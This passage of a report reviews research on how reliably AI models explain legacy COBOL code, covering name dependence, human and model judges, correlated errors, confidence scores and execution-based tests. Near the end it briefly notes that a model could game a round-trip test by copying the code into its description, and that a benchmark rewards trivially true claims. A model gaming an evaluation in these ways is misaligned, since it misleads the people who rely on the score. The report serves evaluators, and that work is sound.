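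The two researchers read 72 explanations of whole files and gave them an average of 1.00 for describing what the file does and 0.85 for describing its purpose. For whole projects, the pipeline matched or improved on the developers' description in 10 of 11 cases. The exception was a caching service, which keeps data ready for other programs to fetch quickly, and there the model again had difficulty with purpose. All the service's COBOL files handled web requests, and the model described those but missed the caching, which the researchers thought was not evident from the code. If the purpose of a bank's program depends on how other systems use it, an explanation of the code alone is likely to miss that purpose too.

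### Does a model follow the names or the logic?

Researchers can test whether a model is guessing from names by changing a program's wording or layout without changing what it does. If the model relies on the program's logic instead, its answers should stay much the same.

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) put a simple fault, such as a loop that stops one step early, in each of 1,307 Java and Python programs and asked ten models to name the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they made harmless edits to the program and asked it again. The model then missed the same fault in 78% of cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a fault in a program for a chess puzzle, but blamed a different line after the researchers renamed a function and a variable and added an irrelevant comment.

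Misleading variable names did the least damage of the edits the researchers compared. Models still found the fault 29% of the time after that edit, compared with 26% after misleading comments and 20% after adding *dead code* (code that never runs). This is a concern for old programs, where outdated comments and abandoned code are common.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the edits. Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the researchers retested only the successes. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, and the model would have missed the fault on a second attempt even on unedited code. Finding a fault is also a different task from explaining a program.

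In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models summarize code after its names are replaced with meaningless ones. GPT-4o recognized a Python program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names. Without them, the model described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. Across a set of similar programs, GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes, which are groups of related functions, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On solutions to programming puzzles, which have short and uninformative names to begin with, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

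GPT-4o was also the judge, and it graded each summary against a reference that stated the program's purpose, so an accurate summary that only described grid updates would lose points. The drop shows that the models had been inferring much of each program's purpose from its names, but it doesn't show that their summaries became false. A model's account of what a legacy program is for may therefore be only as accurate as the names in it. If somebody reused LATE-FEE for a standing charge thirty years ago, the model may give the wrong purpose even when it gets the arithmetic right.

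Misleading names in code can cause more errors than meaningless ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, did worse with confusing names than with anonymous ones. Warning them that the names might be wrong only partly helped. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names also led reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, to make more errors with high confidence. But Le and colleagues got mixed results when they asked models to predict a program's output, and misleading names often did less harm than names made of near-identical characters.

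### What newer models still get wrong

Newer models differ widely in how much they depend on the names in code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether models could predict the exact output of small Python functions. With the original names, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 99% of the time. With random names taken from other software, GPT-5.2 fell to 76% while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 94%, so GPT-5.2's result may have more to do with its settings than its ability. The study used default settings throughout, and both flagship models are now about a year old.

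The best evidence on error handling comes from the same experiment. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted only 15% of the cases where an input made a function stop with an error. The researchers had asked for an output without mentioning errors. When they told the model to consider errors and gave an example, it got 81% of these cases right, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 49% to 98%. An owner should therefore ask explicitly what the program does when something goes wrong. However, with a fuller version of the new instructions, GPT-5.2 also predicted errors that didn't happen, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 81% to 76%.

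A model can also describe the logic correctly and still repeat a wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 programs with deliberately wrong names. The model corrected the names whenever the code was readable. When he scrambled the code and asked the model to restore it, the wrong names remained in every baseline run. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, the model used a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in the accompanying text. Telling it to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any run that tried it. This is a small study by one person, on two programs, and most COBOL is closer to his readable code than to his scrambled code. Still, the results suggest comparing the names in an explanation with the operations it describes, since a contradiction is a warning sign that is easy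 to check for.

Even the newest models can get worse at finding security flaws when code is rearranged in ways that don't change what it does. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, on finding known flaws. They altered the programs using 21 kinds of change that programmers ordinarily make when they tidy code, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function, and used tests to check that the behavior stayed the same. The average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original programs to 19.1% on the altered ones.

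This drop is hard to put down to luck, unlike the 78% in Haroon's experiment. The team ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to nine times on each task, and its success rate on the original code stayed between 62% and 65%. On six of the kinds of rearranged code, its success rate leveled off at about 42%, even with four times the usual budget. In most of the failures the researchers examined, the model stopped with a wrong answer before its budget ran out.

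In one experiment, two versions of a program differed only in that the second had two related function calls in separate files. A model found the flaw in the first version but followed a false lead in the second. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the problem of misread control flow in COBOL, where related steps are often in different paragraphs or programs. The comparison is limited because finding a flaw is harder than describing a program, so a model might miss a flaw in code it could explain correctly.

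The error rates from MITRE and from Lei and colleagues are for 2024 models, so they are too old to show how often a current model is wrong. The 2026 experiments used newer models, but on Python, JavaScript, C and C++, and mostly for tasks other than explanation. None of them measured how often a current model makes a false claim about a COBOL, MUMPS or assembly program, or how much it leaves out. Nor did any of the studies count misread jumps between COBOL paragraphs. Diggs and colleagues concluded that organizations would have to run some tests on their own systems, and the newer results give no reason to drop that advice.

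## Whether reviewers and other models can judge an explanation

When an organization tests a model on the organization's own code, it can ask a developer or a second AI model to judge each explanation by reading it beside the code. This kind of check is the easiest to arrange because neither reviewer has to run the old program. However, the same things that misled the model may also mislead the reviewer.

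### How well people judge claims about code

The most direct evidence on human reviewers is from 2012 and concerns invariants. An *invariant* is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program, such as "the fee is never negative here." Some tools infer possible invariants from a program's runs, and some of these are false because the exception never occurred in those runs. A person then has to separate the true ones from the false, much as a reviewer does with the claims in an AI explanation.

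*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) reports how well 30 students at two Korean universities could tell correct program invariants from incorrect ones. Each student studied a Java program of 35 to 150 statements for 20 to 25 minutes, then marked about a hundred generated invariants as correct or incorrect. The researchers told the students to assume that the program was right, so the study tested whether they could judge faithfulness to the code, not to the programmer's intent. To determine the correct answers, the researchers ran at least 100,000 random tests on each program and examined by hand every invariant that no test had contradicted.

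Two groups of students judged invariants for three programs. Depending on the group and program, students on average rejected 9.1% to 31.7% of the true invariants and accepted 26.1% to 58.6% of the false ones. The table shows two of the six combinations. Its last column, calculated from the averages, is the share of true invariants among those the students accepted.

| Group and program | True ones rejected | False ones accepted | Share true before review | Share true after review |
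|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, stack | 25.5% | 58.6% | 65% | 70% |
| Graduate students, matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% | 82% | 93% |

The graduate students' review removed most of the false invariants, while the undergraduates' removed very few and also discarded a quarter of the true ones.

An employer couldn't easily have picked out the good reviewers in advance. Years of programming experience, grades and confidence all had correlations of 0.3 or less with accuracy. So did the length and complexity of the invariants. But more than 80% of the students misjudged certain invariants. One program, for example, has a function that returns the top item of a stack, or an empty value called null if the stack holds nothing. The tool proposed that the function returns null only when the stack is empty. This is false, though it sounds right, because a user can also put a null on the stack and read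 it back.

The bank's late-fee job can mislead a reviewer in the same way. A reviewer would probably accept the claim "a fee of zero means that the account is not late," but an overdue account with a balance of 66,666.67 also gets a fee of zero, because the field drops the leading digit. Staats and colleagues concluded that in such situations the tool's guess matches what the reviewer expects, and a rare case contradicts both.

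These were students working from paper printouts on code they had never seen, and professionals with a computer might well do better. An earlier study found that false invariants were fairly easy to identify, but its participants had a program-checking tool. But a reviewer of a legacy system is also short of time and unfamiliar with the code, which is usually much longer than 150 statements.

Newer studies have asked people to rate AI explanations rather than find errors in them. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, recruited nine people with master's degrees in computing to rate 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. Three people scored each summary from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and readability. Their agreement about content was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement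 and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high for this kind of work. Agreement was only about 0.2 in an older set of ratings by 226 developers, which the team had considered using.

Even so, in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that all three raters gave the same content score to only 51% of the Java summaries and 32% of the Python ones. For content, the raters gave GPT-4-turbo's Java summaries an average of 4.68 and the original developers' summaries 2.97. Part of that gap may be deserved, since developers' comments are often very short. But the researchers didn't plant false claims and count how many the raters caught, so the highly rated summaries could contain errors that all three raters missed.

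### Can a model do the grading?

A *model judge* is an AI model that grades another model's output. It can read thousands of explanations overnight, which no team of reviewers can do. Researchers usually test a model judge by having it rate summaries that people have already rated and measuring how well the scores agree.

Crupi and colleagues tried five models as judges of summaries. The three small ones were useless, and two of those gave nearly every summary 4 out of 5 for content. GPT-4-turbo was much better, and the team called it a reliable judge of summary quality. He and colleagues then compared it with a stricter standard, the agreement between one human rater and the other two, and added three newer models. These are the results for content:

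| Judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The newer models were no closer to the human ratings than GPT-4-turbo, although they write code far better. Two systems that combine the judgments of several AI agents scored between 0.53 and 0.57. Even on summaries that all three people had scored the same, no judge's agreement with them exceeded 0.68.

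This doesn't prove that the newer models are bad at finding errors. They received the prompt written for the older study, and a different one might suit them better. More importantly, the human scores are opinions. If GPT-5.5 marked a summary down for a wrong condition that three people had overlooked, its agreement with them would fall. The experiment measures whether a model can replace human raters, who have not shown that they catch false claims either.

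The researchers selected some summaries because the three human raters had all given them different content scores, which guaranteed that the raters would agree poorly with one another. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the middle score was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. This made GPT-4-turbo seem better than people. To test the effect of the selection, the researchers used one of the human raters as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater also appeared to beat the other two, by a larger margin than GPT-4-turbo had.

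Other researchers have been more favorable to model judges. The literature review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) cites several studies in which judges' scores closely tracked human scores, one reporting correlations of 0.59 to 0.84. Correlation is an easier standard, however, because a judge only has to put summaries in roughly the right order. A judge that scored every summary one point too high could still have a perfect correlation. That is good enough for choosing between two documentation tools, but an owner deciding whether a particular explanation is safe to use needs the score itself to be accurate.

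A second experiment by Crupi and colleagues is closer to a test of faithfulness. They gave models a function and a description of what it should do, and asked whether the two matched. Checking an explanation requires the same comparison, except that the description is in question rather than the code. The researchers used tests, not human opinion, to determine the right answers. GPT-4-turbo accepted about half of the wrong Java functions. It did better when the researchers planted small bugs in functions it had correctly approved, rejecting at least 88% of the buggy versions. But it also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after edits that didn't change their behavior, so some of its success with the bugs may have come from a tendency to reject any altered code. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

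Model judges may also favor their own work, a tendency that Zheng and colleagues found in a study of chat assistants cited by Crupi and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo showed no such preference when it scored the code summaries, but it scored them one at a time and never had to choose between its own and another's. Even without this bias, a model's approval of its own explanation is not an independent check.

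Adding more judges doesn't solve this unless their scores are checked against an outside standard. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation* (Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote documentation for PyMedPhys, a medical physics library, and four models from the same families scored it on nine criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.68 out of 5, and a Llama model came last with 2.70. The researchers took the judges' agreement as confirming that the method was robust, but no person rated any of the documentation. The judges could have agreed because the Gemini documents were accurate, or because they were long and well organized.

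That study also scores invented details inconsistently. The researchers describe a high hallucination score as good, but their formula reverses the score before adding it to the total. If they used the published formula, GPT-4.1 Nano gained about 0.2 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro by inventing more details, even though the researchers criticize it for inventing the most.

### A confidence score for COBOL summaries

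*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a check designed for AI summaries of COBOL programs that have no reliable documentation. The team, from two Illinois universities and the IT services company Infosys, wanted a number that would show which summaries an owner could use and which an expert should read first. Their full method has five steps.

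1. Three models summarize the same piece of code, usually a paragraph. One is Infosys's own system, built on an OpenAI model, and the others are Llama 3.3 and Grok 3. All three receive descriptions of any other paragraphs that the code calls.
2. A model judge, also from OpenAI, compares the Llama summary with the Infosys summary, and then the Grok summary with the Infosys summary. For each pair it answers "agree," "mostly agree" or "disagree," gives a score from 0 to 10, and lists contradictions and missing details.
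3. A formula averages the two scores, counting any "disagree" as zero. If the judge disagreed both times, the formula also subtracts a penalty, which is larger when the scores are lower.
4. The method measures how sure the model was of its own words, using *perplexity*. If a model gave every word of its summary a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2; if it gave every word a probability of one fifth, the perplexity would be 5. The formula converts 1.2 or less into a confidence of 10 and 8.5 or more into 0, with a straight line between them. It then averages this confidence with the agreement score, giving agreement 60% to 80% of the weight.
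5. A model rates the summary's coverage of the code three times, and the average becomes a score from 2 to 10. The method multiplies the confidence by this score and divides by 10, so a summary with a coverage of 5 loses half its confidence.

The design sensibly checks for contradictions in meaning and ignores differences in wording, which BLEU and ROUGE can't do. It also treats omissions as a separate problem, since three models' explanations of a paragraph can agree perfectly and all leave out its error handling.

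However, the penalty in step 3 has no effect. When the judge disagrees both times, both scores count as zero, so their average is already the lowest result the formula can produce. Two emphatic disagreements therefore get the same score as two hesitant ones.

Colombo and colleagues ran the test on CardDemo, a public COBOL application that Amazon wrote to demonstrate its modernization tools. People with more than 15 years of mainframe experience wrote reference summaries, and expert reviewers used those summaries to decide whether each AI summary was acceptable for operational use.

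| Confidence score | Summaries | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 17 | 16 |
| 4 to just under 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Below 4 | 3 | 0 |

The paper concludes that an organization could automatically put the high-scoring group, 57% of its documentation, into use. In that group, 16 of 17 summaries (94%) were acceptable, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 99.9%. Nearly three in ten of the summaries put into use unread could therefore be unacceptable. The score does seem to have separated better summaries from worse ones, since only 6 of the other 13 were acceptable. If the score were unrelated to quality, a split at least this favorable would happen by chance about once in 200 tries.

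It is unclear how many pieces of code the team tested, because the text refers throughout to 100 but the results table contains 30. The test also left out the paper's main idea, agreement between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the summaries, and the team calculated the score from perplexity and coverage alone. The results are therefore no evidence for or against comparing three models.

The worked scores don't follow from the formulas either. One summary had a perplexity of 7.8 and a coverage of 7.0. The perplexity converts to a confidence of 10 × (8.5 − 7.8) / 7.3, or about 0.96, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives a score of about 0.7. The paper reports 5.5, which moves the summary from the lowest group to the middle one. The formula also gives a score below 3.5 to all five summaries with a perplexity above 6, yet the lowest group has only three members. Perhaps the team used a different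 formula from the one it published. Until somebody repeats the test with consistent numbers, it would be unwise to use any score of this kind to approve a summary that nobody has read.

Colombo and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation. Their method can't detect an error that all the writing models and the judge share.

### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and interest has revived now that AI has made extra versions cheap. The method works well if the versions fail independently, meaning that when one version fails on an input, the others are no more likely to fail on it.

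*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the universities of Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another version that had already passed several million tests.

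Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them actually had, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000.

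The students hadn't copied from each other. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as the handling of boundary values. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson defended it and accused some critics of misdescribing it.

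Mistakes that several models or reviewers make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*. Language models are subject to more causes of these errors than the students were. They learn from much the same text, and when they explain a program they all read the same misleading names and outdated comments.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. An owner who picks the three best models may therefore get three that make many of the same mistakes. The study also found that a model acting as a judge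 marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, and so it overrates models that are weaker than it is.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no more reliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), models answered each hard science question 50 times. In one set of results, they answered consistently on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

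### What agreement is worth

An invented example shows how much correlated errors matter. Three models each judge whether 10,000 claims about a bank's programs are true, and each model misjudges 10% of them. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, misleading names such as LATE-FEE cause all three models to misjudge the same 5% of the claims, and their remaining errors are independent.

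| | Independent errors | Misleading names fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 7,290 | 8,078 |
| Models disagree | 2,700 | 1,421 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 501 |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 5.8% |

If the errors are independent, all three models are wrong in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of cases, and the bank could reasonably trust a unanimous verdict. With the misleading names, all three are wrong in at least 5% of cases, about fifty times as many. The models also agree more often with the misleading names, so the bank would feel more confident even though a unanimous verdict is less reliable. It can't tell the two cases apart from the models' error rates, which are 10% in both.

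Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When each model accepts 10% of false claims, this comes to 1% plus 9% of ρ. The researchers tested 15 models and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Those correlations give 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing a second model from another company is therefore a small improvement, easily lost if the second model is less accurate.

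Pairing models from different families did not reliably reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

They also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The owner asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "an account exactly 30 days late pays the fee" and "an account exactly 30 days late does not pay the fee." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it misses every error where the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

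Adding more judges improves a panel surprisingly little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, by the standard formula 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. A claim about what a COBOL paragraph does usually has a definite answer, and the correlation between models' errors on such claims could be higher or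 lower.

Agreement can still help reviewers decide what to check first. In the same experiment, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where its vote was unanimous. The overall figures imply that it was right on only about 63% of the rest, so an item with a split vote was about four times as likely to be wrong. A reviewer who can't check everything should start with the split votes.

In the invented example, suppose the bank plans to use the first model's answers, 1,000 of which are wrong. If its reviewers read only the 1,421 claims on which the models disagree, about a seventh of the total, and judge them perfectly, they will find 499 of those errors, or about half. If the models' errors were independent, the reviewers would have to read 2,700 claims, but they would find 990 of the errors.

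The other 501 errors are in the unanimous group, at the bottom of the pile, and adding a fourth model that relies on the same names would leave them there. The claim that type 07 customers pay 25 for being late could easily be one of these errors, because the name LATE-FEE could mislead the reviewer as well as all the models.

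## Testing an explanation by running the original program

A misleading field name can fool both a model and a reviewer, but it doesn't affect what the program charges. An owner whose old program still runs can therefore test the claim that type 07 customers pay 25 for being late. If the claim is true, a type 07 customer who has paid on time should be charged no fee. The owner runs the program on such an account, finds a fee of 25, and rejects the claim.

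In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever determines the correct result of a test. New software often lacks a good one, because somebody has to work out by hand what each result should be. For an explanation of a legacy system, the oracle is the original program. Running it shows what it does, but not what anyone intended it to do.

### From a claim to a test

The method has five steps:

1. Split the explanation into claims, each with a condition and a result. "Late accounts pay 1.5%" becomes "when an account of any type except 07 is more than 30 days late, the program stores a fee of 1.5% of its balance."
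2. Choose some inputs that meet the condition and others that narrowly miss it.
3. Work out from the claim alone what the program should store for each input, and write it down before the run.
4. Run the original program on those inputs, in a copy of the live system with the same compiler, settings and data files.
5. Compare the results with the predictions.

Here are five tests of the late-fee job, assuming IBM's compiler:

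| Claim | Account | Predicted fee | Stored fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late accounts pay 1.5% | Type 01, 31 days late, balance 1,000.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 | Pass |
| Late accounts pay 1.5% | Type 01, 30 days late, balance 1,000.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Pass |
| Late accounts pay 1.5% | Type 01, 31 days late, balance 100,000.00 | 1,500.00 | 500.00 | Fail |
| Type 07 accounts pay 25 for being late | Type 07, 31 days late, balance 1,000.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | Pass |
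| Type 07 accounts pay 25 for being late | Type 07, paid on time, balance 1,000.00 | 0.00 | 25.00 | Fail |

Both claims pass on the accounts that most people would try first. One genuine failure shows that a claim is false as worded, but a claim that passes could still fail on another input. After a failure, the tester should check that the test was right and then correct the claim, perhaps by limiting it to balances up to 66,666.66.

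Step 4 is often the most work. The fee paragraph shares its data with the rest of the program, so the tester has to either write a small program that fills the fields and performs the paragraph, or run the whole batch job on a file of invented accounts. Running the whole job is slower, but it includes the effects of everything that happens before the fee calculation. It also lets the tester compare the complete account record with the prediction and find any field that the job changes but the explanation doesn't mention.

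### LegacyCodeBench

Nikita and Thiyagarajan (2026), in *LegacyCodeBench*, automated these steps for COBOL. Their benchmark, which Kalmantic Labs published in January 2026, contains 200 public programs of 300 to 5,000 lines. More than half come from demonstration applications for banking and credit cards. A model reads each program with its copybooks and writes documentation, which receives three scores:

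- *Structural completeness* counts for 30% of the total. Ordinary software lists the program's business rules, data structures, control flow and external calls, and the score measures how well the words of the documentation match that list.
- *Documentation quality* counts for 20%. It rewards the expected sections, valid references to line numbers, a reading level of US grades 8 to 12, and words that explain why and not only what.
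- *Behavioral fidelity* counts for 50%. It is the share of the documentation's claims that agree with the program when it runs.

The benchmark finds claims by searching the documentation for fixed sentence patterns, such as "X is calculated by multiplying Y by Z." It then generates inputs, runs the program and checks the output. If the patterns find fewer than three claims, a language model looks for more, but it can affect the score by no more than 15%. Because the benchmark relies on patterns, the same text should always get the same score, which a model judge can't guarantee. However, Nikita and Thiyagarajan acknowledge that the benchmark may miss claims that are worded unusually.

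Documentation with no testable claim gets zero for behavioral fidelity. Penalizing vagueness is a good idea, but a single claim is enough to avoid the penalty, even a very weak one. For example, "LATE-FEE must be between 0 and 999.99" fits one of the patterns and will pass every test, since the field can't hold any other value.

Some errors reduce the score for the whole program to zero. The benchmark calls them critical failures, and there are five:

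- The documentation leaves out every critical business rule.
- It mentions an input or output variable that doesn't exist.
- At least half of its claims fail when the program runs.
- It doesn't mention the program's error handling.
- More than 70% of the checks on databases, transactions and other external calls fail.

The rule about error handling is especially useful, given how often models overlook errors unless somebody asks about them. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't report how often any of these failures occurred. It gives these overall results:

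| Model | Total | Structural completeness | Documentation quality | Behavioral fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Insights | 92% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| AWS Transform | 88% | 98% | 68% | 91% |
| IBM Granite 13B | 87% | 93% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 92% | 71% | 89% |

Nikita and Thiyagarajan's table contradicts their conclusion that specialized COBOL models (Legacy Insights and AWS Transform) significantly outperform general ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, beat AWS Transform, and all five models are within two points of each other on behavioral fidelity.

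Legacy Insights came first because of its documentation quality score. On the benchmark's web page, Nikita and Thiyagarajan describe that score as "content accuracy," but the formula in the paper mostly measures layout and style. If that score were dropped and the other two kept their relative weights, AWS Transform would lead with 93.6%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 92.9% and Legacy Insights with 91.5%. AWS Transform's lead would also be doubtful, because 45 of the programs come from Amazon's own CardDemo. Nobody has checked whether the models saw these public programs in training.

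A behavioral fidelity of 90% is also hard to interpret. Many of the programs use a database or CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software, and the benchmark can't execute those parts without a mainframe, so it compares them with 16 fixed patterns. Matching a pattern may show that the documentation mentions an update to the accounts table, but only a run would show which accounts change. The paper doesn't report how much of the 90% comes from execution and how much from matching. Matching probably matters most in the 59 hardest programs, which are also the most like a bank's.

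Results from the executed part may not hold under another compiler. The benchmark compiles every program with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and compilers can differ in how they handle a value that is too large for its field. A bank that uses IBM's compiler should use it for these tests too.

No COBOL programmer has taken the test, so nobody knows whether an experienced one would score above or below 90%. Nikita and Thiyagarajan propose giving 20 of the programs to at least five experts. Until someone does this, the benchmark is more useful as a design that an owner could copy than as evidence that models understand COBOL.

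### Tests that a model writes from the explanation

A language model can turn claims into tests without fixed sentence patterns. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) tried this on model-written comments on Java functions. They first compared 540 such comments with the code and found inaccurate statements in at least half of those from StarCoder, a third of those from GPT-3 and a fifth of those from GPT-4. These rates are now only of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

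GPT-3 listed the testable properties in one of its own comments, each in the form "when this condition holds, the function does that," and then wrote three tests for each property. The prompt included the function's name and inputs but not the code inside, because a model that can see the code may write tests that match the code instead of the comment. According to one comment, a function returns an empty value if it doesn't recognize a column. When the test requested an unknown column, the function stopped with an error. This result shows a developer which statement is wrong and gives an input that proves it.

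A model also writes bad tests, so one failure doesn't settle the matter until somebody has looked at it. To score comments automatically, Kang and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose that a test passes with probability p₁ if the comment is accurate and p₂ if it isn't. After a passes and b failures, the odds that the comment is accurate are

prior odds × (p₁ / p₂)ᵃ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))ᵇ.

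If p₁ were 80% and p₂ were 60%, each failure would halve the odds and each pass would raise them by a third, so it would take between two and three passes to make up for one failure. In the experiment, the score worked best when a failure counted more than ten times as much as a pass. A comment with one false statement and five true ones counted as inaccurate, although most of its tests would pass. The formula also treats the tests as independent, but three tests of the same property are unlikely to be.

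Given a random accurate comment and a random inaccurate one, the accurate comment would have the better score about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest result, but none of the nine existing methods tested, including BLEU and asking GPT-3 directly, had a significant relationship with accuracy. One cutoff removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of the comments are inaccurate initially, 27% of those that remain will still be inaccurate, so this filter is far too weak to be used alone for approving comments.

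Some of the false alarms had simple causes. One test tried to read a file that didn't exist. Another tested a property that the model had made up. The comment was only a warning that a function might disappear in a future version, but the model inferred that calling it would have no effect.

Later tools were designed to reduce such errors. *METAMON* (2025) reverses the procedure. An ordinary test generator first records what the program does, and a model then checks whether the documentation matches. In a trial on 9,482 pairs of documentation and code, 72% of the inconsistencies it reported were real, and it found 48% of those present. The recorded behavior is reliable, but the comparison still depends on the model's interpretation.

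*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) uses a second version of a function to catch bad tests. A model writes tests from the function's documentation. If the original function fails one of them, the model writes a new function from the same documentation, and the tool runs the tests on that too. A test that the new function also fails was probably wrong, so the tool ignores it. If the new function passes, the documentation and the original code probably disagree. But the tool reports nothing if the new function fails any test that the original passed, because the new function may then be faulty.

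The researchers tested the tool on 71 pieces of incorrect Java documentation and on developers' later corrections of them. Using the generated tests alone, it found 41 of the errors and raised 27 false alarms. With the second program, it found 15 errors but raised only two false alarms. False alarms matter more when errors are rare. When only 10% of the documentation in the test was wrong, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 88% to 39%. In real projects, the tool found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies worth reporting, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

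Kiecker and colleagues wanted to avoid wasting developers' time, so they accepted that the tool would miss most errors. For a bank about to rely on thousands of rules, missed errors are a greater danger than wasted time, so it would do better to use the tests alone and pay people to examine every failure. The second program also can't remove every false alarm. Most of the false alarms in the real projects arose because the tests and the new function shared a false assumption, which is another case of correlated errors.

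### Rebuilding the program from its explanation

In a *round-trip test*, a model rebuilds code from an explanation alone, and a tester runs the rebuilt code and the original on the same inputs. Nobody has to split the explanation into claims. The test can also reveal omissions, since an exception missing from the explanation will usually be missing from the rebuilt code too.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, developed the test to compare models. Each model described some Python code and then rewrote the code from its own description. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed the original's tests. On a set of short programming problems, the models' scores correlated at 0.96 with their scores on the usual code-writing test.

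A round trip can succeed even if the description is useless, because a model may guess a function's code from its name and the code around it. Allamanis and colleagues measured this by repeating the test with no description, only an instruction to implement the function. Gemini 1 Pro rebuilt 34.8% of the functions with its descriptions and about 15% without them. Only the difference, 19.6 percentage points, is evidence that the descriptions helped. The researchers also warned that a model could get a perfect score by copying the code into the description, so an owner should check that an explanation is in English.

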